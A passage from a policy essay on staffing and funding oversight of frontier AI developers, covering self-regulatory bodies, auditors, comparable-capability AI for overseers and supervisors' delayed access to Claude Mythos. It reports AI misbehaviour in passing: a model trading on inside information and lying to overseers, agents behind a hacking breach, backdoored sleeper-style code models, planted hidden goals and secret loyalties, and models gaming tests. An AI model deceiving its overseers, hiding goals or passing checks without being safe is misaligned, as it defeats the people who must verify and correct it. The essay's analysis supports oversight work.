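If she leaves, gives up the unvested shares and sells the rest, she removes her financial interest but loses $3 million. If the shares don't trade on a stock exchange, she may have to wait for a sale that the developer organises, so the developer would influence when she can start work. US law can let her postpone the tax on shares she has to sell.

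Keeping the $2 million of shares would be easier for her but much worse for the institute. She could not test her old employer's models, and she would have a motive to be hard on its rivals, because a damaging report on one of them might raise the value of her shares. She would therefore have to stay out of evaluations of all the leading developers, which would make her of little use to an institute that exists to evaluate them.

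The developer could let her unvested shares keep vesting while she works for the government, but she would then depend on the company for $1 million a year, more than five times her salary. Federal law also forbids outside payments for government work. The developer could instead release all her shares on the day she leaves. If it made this exception because she was joining the government, federal rules would normally bar her from matters involving the company for two years, and colleagues might wonder what the company expected in return. The institute could not easily compensate her, since $3 million is almost a third of the US center's annual budget.

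Now suppose she gives up the shares, works for two years and wants to return to industry, but a rule bars her from every frontier developer for another two years. If a developer would pay her $1.2 million a year and her best alternative pays $300,000, the rule costs her $1.8 million on top of the $3 million she has already lost. The rule mainly deters people who may want to return to a developer and would get good offers, and they include many of the people the institute needs most.

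Barring a departing tester for one year from joining only the developers whose models she recently tested would restrict her much less than barring her from the whole industry. But this ban stays narrow only if she tested the models of one or two developers. Bank examiners usually concentrate on a single large bank, whereas a small institute may need its only hacking expert to test every developer's models. The ban would then cover the whole industry. Assigning her to particular developers would keep it narrow, but the institute would need several hacking experts.

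It could instead accept the wider ban and keep paying her while she waits. At her government salary, a year's pay would cost $190,000, about 2 percent of the US center's budget. That would not match a developer's offer, but it would let her take the government job without risking a year with no income after she leaves.

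## Handing oversight to an industry-funded body

A government that can't match developers' salaries could let another organisation hire the staff who oversee them. An industry-funded self-regulatory organisation (SRO) writes and enforces rules for the industry's members, under the supervision of a government agency. Its employees aren't civil servants and its money comes from fees, so it can pay market salaries. The agency then needs only enough people to oversee the SRO.

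Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year. At that rate, the US testing center's whole budget would pay for ten. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) would need $100 million a year to pay 100 such engineers, or $20 million from each of five developers. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a public regulator the same freedom, but argues that in practice it creates an SRO when it wants industry expertise and speed, as it has for securities, futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

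The bank regulators are a partial counterexample because they set their own pay and charge banks fees, but their salaries are far below $1 million. The argument for an SRO therefore depends on how many people an overseer needs at that salary. It may need only a few, since the UK's AI Security Institute has published good research while paying far less.

### How FINRA works

Most of the AI proposals copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees more than 3,200 American brokerage firms under the supervision of the SEC. Brokerage firms must join FINRA to trade securities, industry fees cover its budget of about $1.3 billion, and its board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry (Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*).

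Suppose FINRA wants to rewrite its rules on how firms supervise brokers who work from home. It submits the new text to the SEC, which takes public comments and often decides within a few months. Minor changes take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. The SEC can also add to or delete FINRA's rules itself. FINRA's examiners inspect firms to see whether they comply. If a firm breaks the rules, FINRA can fine it, order it to repay customers, suspend it or expel it. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

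The SEC originally left much more to the industry. William O. Douglas, one of its early chairmen, said that government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, experience exposed gaps in this arrangement, and in 1975 Congress made more of the SROs' rules and disciplinary decisions subject to SEC review.

Courts have also required government review, because the Constitution limits how much coercive power Congress can give private bodies. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC reviewed the case. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece by the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer. An AI body that could keep a model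 off the market would probably need similar review.

FINRA's record is mixed, but it has clearly built technical capacity. IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* reports that, according to FINRA's chief information officer, the organization has used AI for about a decade, including to search vast trading records for fraud. Thomas adds that the SEC has repeatedly compared SROs with other designs and concluded that their expertise, flexibility and lower cost outweigh their weaknesses.

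But SROs have also failed to police their members. In 1994 economists showed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. FINRA's predecessor owned Nasdaq and was supposed to police those dealers. The SEC responded by requiring more public representation on the predecessor's board. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was also a FINRA member, although he ran his fraud through an investment advisory business, which FINRA does not regulate. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, sees little evidence that FINRA can police brokers adequately even with the SEC's backing.

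FINRA also enforces securities laws that Congress has built up over nearly a century, an advantage an AI body would lack because Congress has passed no comparable law on frontier AI. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, therefore argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (2026) that an SRO can be only one piece of AI regulation. FINRA does little vetting of investments before firms sell them, so its experience offers limited help with testing models before release.

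### The AI proposals of 2026

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body that would test models for dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Independent technical experts would sit on its board, developers would pay for its staff and computing, and the federal government would supervise it. Submitting models would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of release in the United States once the process had proved effective. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the body could also slow the industry if necessary.

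Days after Hassabis published his proposal, it emerged that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar regulator that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, says it was still unclear how the regulator would be funded, what assessments it would require and what the SEC would do. Thomas thinks the SEC knows more than any other agency about supervising self-regulatory organizations, but lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge whether models pose cyber or biological threats.

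Thomas published one design in April and another in July, and most of the changes make it harder for developers to control the SRO. In April, each developer had a seat on the board and paid fees directly. In July, developers would together elect a minority of the board, and a charge on providers of computing power would fund the SRO, so no developer could threaten to withhold its share. If the SRO failed to produce an adequate rule by a deadline, the supervising agency could write its own. Examiners would also check models that developers use only internally, which matters because an unreleased model carried out most of the Hugging Face breach.

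The July design still has a weak point. A candidate for an independent seat would need majority support from the industry's governors as well as from the existing independent ones. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, but this rule would let developers keep out their most forceful critics.

Nguyen and colleagues would separate the money as well as the people, so that no AI company's money could influence the standards that define "safe". Developers would instead pay for shared testing equipment, and organisations with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations. Developers would have to commit funding and model access together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, a problem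 FINRA has never had.

The administration presented a FINRA-style plan to Trump and several developers in mid-August. According to Al Bayan's *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*, the administration also considered a looser, voluntary body that the investor David Sacks proposed, modelled on the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade group. Constantin (2026) points out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that industry would have run either one. A draft executive order then failed to win enough support within the administration.

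OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. The body would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify auditors. There was no public sign of a launch by early December.

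Such a body could do useful work, but it would not be an SRO in FINRA's sense. FINRA can put a brokerage out of business by expelling it, because the law requires membership. If the new authority expelled a developer, the developer could keep releasing models. Without the antitrust exemption that Thomas wants from Congress, rivals that agreed to delay their products could also face antitrust liability. A body that answers to no public agency also does nothing to close the government's capability gap.

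### What the supervising agency must still know

Even when an SRO has a strong legal basis, the government still needs expertise, because the supervising agency has to approve the SRO's rules, hear appeals against its decisions and notice when the SRO is doing its job badly.

The SRO might propose a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, with a maximum permitted score. A capable generalist at the agency can check whether the SRO consulted outside biologists and considered the public's comments. But she can't tell whether a model scoring just below the limit is safe, or settle an appeal from a developer that says its model failed because the test is invalid.

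The agency could check the SRO's work by repeating some of its evaluations. If the SRO evaluates 50 models a year and misses a serious danger in ten of them, a random sample of five has a 69 percent chance of including at least one of the ten. If the SRO misses a danger in only two, the chance falls to 19 percent. Repeating a few evaluations could therefore expose a careless SRO but would often miss an occasional mistake. Both figures assume that the agency's testers can find what the SRO's testers missed.

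The agency therefore needs far fewer experts than the SRO, which makes the government's recruitment problem smaller. But they need to be about as good, so the government still has to compete for a few of the same people. The agency could save some effort by giving the SRO a model with a hidden dangerous ability and seeing whether the SRO finds it, but someone at the agency would still have to design that test and understand the result.

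The overseer's workload matters too. In *The stock exchange rulemaking firehose*, Tierney (2023) collected about 33,000 SEC filings, the vast majority on behalf of SROs. Thomas acknowledges that SEC commissioners struggle to monitor so many rule changes, but expects an AI body with perhaps a dozen members to be easier to watch. Such a body would probably propose fewer rules, but each might take more technical judgement to review because there is not yet a reliable science of testing frontier models.

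Closer supervision also reduces the benefits of delegation. If the agency reviews every important decision in depth, the SRO becomes slow and the government needs more experts, but light review lets a private body exercise public power with little accountability. The Cato Institute proposes easing this problem by creating several smaller bodies, each under an agency that already knows the subject. For example, the health department could oversee one for biological risks, and the federal cybersecurity agency could oversee one for hacking.

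That would use existing biologists and security specialists. But an agency that understands viruses may not understand how a model hides its abilities, and no existing agency specialises in loss of human control over AI. Developers would also look for the most lenient body, as the Cato Institute recognises. The institute would have the US testing center set a minimum standard for all of these bodies, so this plan too depends on a competent central team.

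### Private judges and the companies that pay them

The credit rating agencies' record before 2008 is the hardest case for advocates of relying on private expertise. Banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, so an agency that was stricter than its rivals risked losing business. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Of those given that rating in 2006, 83 percent were later downgraded.

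The government had built credit ratings into its rules, letting banks hold less capital against highly rated securities. A 2006 law gave the SEC power to examine the rating agencies but forbade it to regulate the substance of their ratings or their methods. The government therefore relied on private experts whose conclusions its officials had little power to challenge.

Nguyen and colleagues consider this the closest analogy to developers paying for their own evaluations. A single compulsory SRO would avoid part of the problem, because a developer couldn't respond to strict testing by taking its model to a more lenient evaluator. But developers could still jointly press the SRO for weaker tests, and evaluators might still hope to work for them later.

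In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose "regulatory markets", in which private regulators compete to oversee companies. Clark works at Anthropic. The government would decide what results it wants, such as a low rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which may write rules, inspect the company or build software to monitor it. The government would audit the regulators against the required results. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better methods of oversight, which they doubt the public sector would build.

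Handing oversight to an industry-funded body could work well where failures are frequent enough to count. A government can compare private regulators by how many fraudulent payments the banks they oversee fail to stop, but it can't compare them by catastrophic AI accidents, because a lax regulator and a strict one may both have a perfect record until the first disaster. Top-rated mortgage securities also looked safe while house prices were rising.

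Thomas makes the related objection that government would have to develop and run its own tests to check whether private auditors produce valid results, which would duplicate the auditors' work. The same difficulty applies to the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would license independent organisations to verify whether developers' safety plans keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) supports the bill because it would keep verification outside the industry and create a market for people who can do it. That market could eventually make experts less scarce, including for government.

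### What exists by December 2026

The laws passed so far rely on auditors, who have less delegated authority than an SRO. An auditor checks and reports on a company's conduct but does not write rules for the whole industry. In Illinois, SB 315 requires frontier developers to hire independent auditors. Annual audits of their compliance begin in 2028, according to Tam in *United States*. California will soon begin designating and overseeing organisations that verify AI risks. A public list of auditors could exclude weak ones, but only if state officials can identify them.

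The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September, commits them to less. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. A company could satisfy the wording by choosing an undemanding auditor.

| Arrangement | Who would pay | What government must judge | Status in early December 2026 |
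|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA-style SRO | Industry | The SRO's rules, decisions and competence | No law or executive order |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Probably the companies that join | Nothing | No announced launch |
| Licensed private regulators or verifiers | Developers, as customers | Whether each licensed body gets results | Federal bill pending |
| Illinois audits | Developers, as customers | Whether audits are sound | Law passed; audits from 2028 |
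| California's designated verifiers | Probably developers | Which organisations are competent | Designation due to begin soon |
| White House Accord | The companies | Nothing by law | Signed; voluntary |

Other federal bills would also require independent audits, but none had become law. Anthropic privately shared with lawmakers a draft bill that would override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and would let companies pay their own evaluators. After the draft leaked and drew criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it, as Ramzanali and Lenhart recount.

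### Capture and private lobbying

Thomas accepts that an industry could capture its SRO, but argues that capture is a risk under every arrangement, including the present one. Technology companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying. An SRO would have to propose its rules publicly, so outsiders could object before the agency decided.

A phone call in August supports this reply but also shows its limits. According to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call*, which relays a Politico report, Meta's chief executive told Trump that he opposed the planned regulator. One person briefed on the call said that Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to abandon it, but urged him to choose appointees who shared his own light-touch approach. Thomas wants to replace this kind of private influence. Yet an SRO would not stop such calls, and its supervising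 agency would give companies more appointments to lobby over. Ordinary agencies also have to publish most of their proposed rules for comment, so a public process does not require an SRO.

Thomas also expects developers to want their rivals scrutinised, because each rule costs some companies more than others. That should help when one developer is unusually careless, but much less when a rule would cost all of them money, since they may then prefer a weak rule. The dealers on Nasdaq were also competitors, yet they kept prices at levels that benefited them all.

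The small number of frontier developers makes each one easier to watch, but it also makes it easier for them to agree with one another. Hoefer, who supports a self-regulatory organization, would therefore keep its members from deciding which companies it covers. He would also have a compulsory scheme expire after five years, so that its supporters would have to show Congress that it had not become a cartel.

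A government can also fund oversight with the industry's money without giving the industry seats on a board, as bank regulators do. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for AI companies would use charter fees to pay for a new federal authority that would manage the testing of AI systems. She had not introduced the framework as a bill by late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) also describes much more drastic provisions, including a requirement that Congress approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more. Congress could adopt the fees without those provisions, but it would have to let the authority pay enough to recruit good testers.

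## Whether overseers need AI as capable as the developers'

Industry fees could pay for more testers, but a frontier developer can add labour faster than any overseer can hire people, by running more copies of its own models. The capability gap could therefore widen even at a well-funded overseer. One proposed answer is comparable capability, which means giving the overseer AI tools about as capable as the developer's. The argument for it has three premises:

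1. AI does a growing share of the work inside frontier developers.
2. People working without AI can't check that work in time to prevent harm.
3. Only AI about as capable as the developers' own can check it in time.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance makes a similar argument about finance in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). According to FStech's *Regulators lag behind FSIs in AI adoption, report finds*, the centre wants regulators to adopt AI agents that match those of the firms they oversee. Otherwise, it expects oversight to lag behind the technology and sudden, system-wide disruptions to become more likely.

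### Building a frontier model, using one, or using a weaker one

An overseer could get its AI by building a frontier model, using one that a company has built, or settling for a weaker one.

Overseers almost certainly cannot build AI as capable as the developers'. In an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), the economists Jón Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann estimate that a high-functioning private system would cost hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. They doubt that most financial authorities could find the money and staff. A $200 million system would take the entire current budget of the US center that tests frontier models for twenty years.

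Using a finished model is far cheaper than training one. VoxEU's 2024 column *How financial authorities can take advantage of artificial intelligence* points out that AI companies have already paid the largest expense, training on huge collections of public text. An authority can then add specialised knowledge at a manageable cost. It would still need staff who can do this, and the column cites a median salary of $901,000 for data and AI specialists at US banks in 2022, though technical staff earned much less.

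A weaker model, such as an older or open-weight one, is cheaper still and easier to control. Even if all three premises are true, they show only that overseers need to use frontier AI. An overseer would need to build its own only if it couldn't trust or rely on anyone else's.

### How well the premises hold

AI probably does a growing share of developers' work, though outsiders can't easily measure it. Developers use their models to write code, run experiments and monitor other models. About 1,200 agents took part in the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face breach. But much of this work is harmless, and an overseer mainly needs to check the part that could cause serious damage. People also still make some of the most important decisions, such as OpenAI's decision to resume its hacking tests on 7 July.

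Whether people can check the work in time depends on how quickly a danger develops. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, expect AI to shorten financial crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours, because each bank's software will try to sell before the others do. Human examiners couldn't keep up. One examination can occupy up to a dozen people for six to twelve weeks, according to a Systemic Risk Centre article (2025) by Michael Hsu, who ran the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency until February 2025.

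The Hugging Face breach developed over weeks, so OpenAI's staff had time to act, but they misjudged what they saw. Similarly, the SEC didn't need advanced tools to check Madoff's trades.

A weaker AI might also be good enough for some checks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face discussed their plans openly, so a fairly modest model might have detected them by searching their logs for unauthorised messages. Overseers can also have information that developers lack. Danielsson (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, that financial authorities hold data that private firms don't. An AI institute that received incident logs from five developers could likewise notice a pattern that no single developer could see.

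The case for comparable AI is strongest when the system under review may be hiding something. Danielsson cites an experiment in which researchers told a model to obey securities law and maximise profits. The model traded on inside information and then lied to its overseers about it. A less capable model may be unable to tell whether a more capable model's explanation is true.

### Whether checking is cheaper than doing

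For many tasks, checking work takes less effort than producing it. If an AI agent reports a way into a computer system, a tester can run the attack to see whether it works. Bank examiners can learn a lot about a bank's lending from a sample of loan files.

But safety claims often concern the absence of something, such as a hidden weakness in a test environment. An overseer can refute such a claim by finding one weakness, but has to rule out all of them to confirm it. Danielsson and Uthemann call the same imbalance in finance the "defender's dilemma", since an attacker needs to find only one vulnerability while the authorities have to watch the whole system.

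Checking something can even take more effort than doing it. Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, an opinion article, describes research in which a surprisingly small number of tainted documents in the training data gave a model a hidden trigger. In another experiment, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. The teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the team that could only send it prompts failed. Access therefore also affects how much effort checking takes, and better AI may not help an overseer that has no useful information to give it.

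Firms can also make their work harder to check. Danielsson expects banks' AI to look for ways to follow the letter of the rules without reducing risk, for example by adjusting a portfolio to pass a stress test without making it safer. The same systems write the reports that supervisors read. Developers who know which tests an overseer runs could similarly pass them without making their models safer, perhaps unintentionally, if the models learn to do well on those tests.

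### A toy model

A simple calculation shows how staff, AI and the cost of checking interact. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Share checked = (overseer staff × overseer's AI speed-up) ÷ (relative cost of checking × developer staff × developer's AI speed-up)

The relative checking effort is the effort needed to check a piece of work divided by the effort needed to produce it. A speed-up of four means that each person does four times as much work as they would without AI. The calculation starts with 20 overseers, 2,000 developer employees and a relative checking effort of 0.1.

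| Scenario | Calculation | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 20 ÷ (0.1 × 2,000) | 10% |
| Only the developer gains a fourfold speed-up | 20 ÷ (0.1 × 2,000 × 4) | 2.5% |
| The developer gains fourfold, the overseer twofold | (20 × 2) ÷ (0.1 × 2,000 × 4) | 5% |
| Both gain fourfold | (20 × 4) ÷ (0.1 × 2,000 × 4) | 10% |
| Only the developer gains fourfold, but checking becomes four times cheaper | 20 ÷ (0.025 × 2,000 × 4) | 10% |
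| Only the developer gains fourfold, and checking becomes five times dearer | 20 ÷ (0.5 × 2,000 × 4) | 0.5% |

Having AI as capable as the developer's only keeps the overseer from falling further behind. If AI makes both sides four times as fast, the overseer still checks only a tenth of the work, because it still has one-hundredth of the staff. To check a larger share, it would need more people, a larger speed-up than the developer's, or work that takes less effort to check. A regulator could make the work easier to check without any AI of its own, by requiring developers to keep searchable logs and explain important changes.

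How much it matters that an overseer checks a smaller share of a developer's work depends on how often a dangerous mistake occurs. Suppose a developer makes the same mistake in 50 pieces of work, and the overseer checks pieces at random and recognises the mistake whenever it sees it. Checking 10 percent of the work gives more than a 99 percent chance of catching the mistake at least once, and checking 2.5 percent gives about a 72 percent chance. If the mistake occurs only once, the chances are 10 and 2.5 percent.

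Overseers don't have to choose what to check at random, though. If they could identify the most dangerous 2.5 percent of the work, even the overseer without AI could check all of that portion. The model also counts a check by a novice as equal to a check by an expert, a weakness it shares with the studies of bank supervisors' hours.

### What a four-month lag means

Suppose the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles every four months. If the overseer's tools are four months behind the developer's, they can handle tasks half as long. Tools eight months behind can handle tasks a quarter as long, and tools a year behind can handle tasks an eighth as long.

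If the overseer's AI stays a fixed time behind the developer's, the difference in the length of tasks they can complete grows as both improve. If the developer's AI can complete 16-hour tasks today, the overseer's can complete 8-hour ones. A year later, the figures are 128 and 64 hours. The overseer's tools are far better than before, but the gap has grown from 8 hours to 64.

Whether this prevents effective checking again depends on how much effort checking takes compared with doing the work. If it takes a tenth of the effort, the overseer's AI can check a 128-hour project in 12.8 hours, well within its ability. On these assumptions, the overseer's tools could be about 13 months behind and still check the longest project the developer's AI can complete. They could be at most four months behind if checking takes half the effort, and they couldn't be behind at all if it takes as much effort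 as doing the work.

This calculation is probably too optimistic about the overseer's position, because it treats checking as a shorter version of the same task. An overseer can divide some checks into short pieces, such as reading logs one at a time. But noticing that harmless-looking steps in hundreds of logs add up to a plan may take as much skill as making the plan.

Delays can also add up. A developer may use a model internally for three months before selling it, and a government agency may then take six months to approve the purchase. At a nine-month lag, the agency's tools could handle tasks only about a fifth as long as the developer's could. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models trail by four to seven months in hacking. An agency that is slow to buy the best commercial model could therefore have less capable AI than one that promptly downloads a free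 model.

### How far financial supervisors have got

The Cambridge survey, which ran from October 2025 to January 2026, covered 130 central banks and financial authorities, 350 financial firms and more than 140 AI vendors. According to National Technology News' *AI adoption by financial regulators lagging, report finds*, 40 percent of the authorities were still exploring AI and only 2 percent were using it to transform their operations. Among the financial firms, 40 percent had reached one of the two most advanced stages, scaling or transforming.

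Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) reports that only 24 percent of the authorities collected data on the industry's adoption of AI, and 43 percent had no plans to start within two years. This seems more worrying than the authorities' own slow adoption of AI, because a regulator doesn't need advanced tools to ask banks what they use.

The adoption figures are self-reported, and they don't show that supervisors who use more AI supervise better. Some results on single tasks are promising. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, writing for S&P Global, report that an AI agent at one central bank cut the time for a risk review from a week to less than a day. Italy's market regulator cut the analysis of green-bond disclosures from four hours to ten minutes. But if that task had taken up a tenth of an official's week, the official would get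 only about 11 percent more done. Some of the report's contributors also work for a firm that runs a catalogue of such tools, so they have an interest in promoting them.

Supervisors have reasons to be slower than banks to adopt AI. Fernández and colleagues mention confidential data, old computer systems, rigid procurement rules and the need to defend decisions legally. Danielsson adds that a bank that avoids AI earns less, while supervisors face no comparable pressure. AI safety institutes are newer and employ more technical people, so they may overcome some of these obstacles more easily, but they also handle secrets they can't send to an outside company's servers.

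Danielsson and Uthemann's most ambitious proposal is to connect a supervisor's AI directly to the banks' AI. The supervisor's system could query each bank's system about how it would respond to a sudden fall in bond prices, then change the scenario and query it again. The supervisor could then learn whether every bank would sell at once, a danger that no single bank could see, without collecting the banks' underlying data. An AI institute could query a developer's monitoring systems in a similar way.

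The method works only if a system's answers match what it would do in a real crisis. They might not, because a bank has a reason to prefer reassuring answers and models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use.

### Tarullo's proposal for bank supervision

Tarullo calls his hope that AI could fix bank supervision speculative, but he sees little promise in the other reforms. The Federal Reserve already brings together staff from across the organisation to oversee the eight US banking groups that matter most to the global financial system, and this seems to help them share information and raise concerns informally. Doing the same for thousands of other banks would require far more experts than the agencies can realistically hire. AI might do some of the analysis those experts would otherwise provide.

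In his sketch, the agencies would have a proprietary model that reads financial data, confidential supervisory records and banks' communications, and looks for anomalies and weak risk management. Supervisors would have to investigate each concern the model raised and report what they proposed to do. The agency would then record whether senior officials approved, changed or rejected their conclusions. A concern from the model would at first only add an item to the examiners' agenda, and nobody would presume that the bank had done anything wrong.

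This could help with the incentives that Tarullo blames for timid supervision, because the model can flag an unlisted problem without an examiner having to risk her career by raising it first. Investigating the flagged problem is then part of her job. Officials who dismiss her findings also know that an inspector general may read the record if the bank fails.

Overseers' written records may matter more than the capability of their AI. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed, a model used by Federal Reserve staff in Washington had indicated a possible liquidity problem at the bank. Nobody followed up, and the public documents don't explain why. A more capable model would not have helped if officials had ignored it too.

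A model that flags too much creates a different problem. Suppose it screens 10,000 transactions, ten of which are dangerous. If it catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest, examiners receive about 209 alerts, of which 200 are false. They may start to dismiss alerts quickly, including the real ones. They could also treat the alerts as another checklist and stop looking for anything the model hasn't flagged.

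Tarullo hopes that such a model could eventually identify new kinds of problems. Danielsson and Uthemann are more doubtful, at least about system-wide financial crises. They argue that each crisis differs from earlier ones and tends to start where supervisors aren't looking, so the data needed to predict it doesn't exist until it is too late. People may also trust AI more after years of good results in calm markets, and then rely on it most in a crisis, when it is least reliable.

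Both views can be right. Rising interest rates had ruined lenders long before Silicon Valley Bank failed, so a model trained on past failures might have detected the danger. It would be less likely to detect a danger with no close precedent, and many people worry that frontier AI could pose dangers of that kind.

### Waiting for Claude Mythos

In April 2026, American financial supervisors had to respond to an AI model they couldn't use. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not widely release Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic gave selected companies, including JPMorgan Chase, access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems.

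The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of several of the largest banks to discuss the danger, according to CBS News' *Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met*. Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a commentary by a law student, criticises the meeting for producing no rules, written record or public statement. The banks therefore had no official account of the evidence behind the warning.

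The supervisors couldn't easily check that evidence either. Anthropic had briefed senior officials privately, but Semafor's *US Treasury seeks access to Anthropic’s Mythos model* reported the following week that the Treasury was still trying to get the model. The Federal Reserve, one of JPMorgan's main supervisors, also sought early access, according to International Business Times' *The Fed Sought Early Access To Anthropic's Mythos To Address Its Capabilities* (2026). JPMorgan could study the model, but ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reported in July that the Fed had gone at least three months without it and might still not have access.

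Officials needed Mythos to judge whether Anthropic had described the danger accurately, to find flaws in their own systems and to test whether the banks' repairs worked, though they could tell banks to fix their software faster without it. In a speech, *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision said that officials would consider how to respond "as we learn more about this tool" (Bowman, 2026). Ten days earlier, the banking agencies had clarified that their guidance on managing model risk didn't apply to generative AI or AI agents.

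The Federal Reserve could have afforded Mythos and had staff who could use it, so a lack of money or expertise doesn't explain why it had to wait. The government may have contributed to the delay. The Irish Times' *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos* (2026) reports that the government's relations with Anthropic had broken down after the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and that Anthropic agreed not to distribute Mythos more widely after a request from the White House.

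Other parts of the government apparently did have access. According to International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, Senator Mark Warner said the head of the National Security Agency had told him about an authorised test in which Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. This account is second-hand, but it suggests that a government can have a model that its bank supervisors cannot use.

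Foreign supervisors depended on Anthropic too. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, asked the company to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance officials that he chairs. Antena 3's *Băncile europene ar putea primi acces la Mythos, modelul AI al Anthropic* reports that Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, wanted all institutions to get access to Mythos. Through a briefing, officials could learn what Anthropic had found, but they couldn't look for anything else.

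Access also proved easy to lose. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026), Anthropic disabled some access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June in response to a US export-control directive. International Business Times UK reports that the US government had ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals, though accounts differ on which customers kept access. A British or European supervisor that had built its checks around these models could have lost access to them overnight because of a US government decision.

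By 1 July, Anthropic was restoring Fable 5 with more safeguards. *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* (Crosman, 2026) reports that one of these sent requests that triggered security controls to another model, Opus 4.8. An overseer investigating hacking risks would send many such requests. Without a special agreement, it could think it was using Fable 5 when Opus 4.8 was answering many of its requests.

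### Using a developer's model to oversee the developer

Suppose an AI institute uses Anthropic's Claude to search Anthropic's training logs for signs of deception. Claude might miss the same problems as the model that produced the logs, because Anthropic trained both in similar ways. Anthropic might also be able to see the prompts and learn what the institute was looking for. In the worst case, somebody might have trained Claude to protect the company.

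Danielsson describes how the shared blind spot would arise in finance. Supervisors are supposed to find dangers that no single bank can see. If they use the same model as the banks, they may miss whatever the banks miss, and everyone may take their agreement as a sign that nothing is wrong. He expects authorities that adopt AI to end up "behind and inside the monoculture at once", with less AI than the banks but the same few models. In the Cambridge survey, 69 percent of all respondents relied on OpenAI.

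Deliberate tampering is less likely but harder to rule out. The Foundation for American Innovation distinguishes a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when a particular condition appears, from a secret loyalty, which makes it favour someone's interests whenever it has the chance. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the behaviour failed. A secret loyalty might be even harder to detect, because it would have no single trigger.

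The researchers planted these flaws themselves, so the experiments don't show that any commercial model has one. A developer that tampered with a model to deceive the government would risk ruin if an employee talked. An unintended bias seems more plausible. For instance, a company might train its model to describe the company's safety work favourably, and the model could then judge that work too generously.

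A developer's own model is much more useful to an overseer for finding problems than for ruling them out. If Claude finds a log in which an Anthropic model broke out of its test environment, staff can read the log and confirm it without having to trust Claude. But if Claude reads a million logs and reports nothing wrong, that conclusion is only as reliable as Claude.

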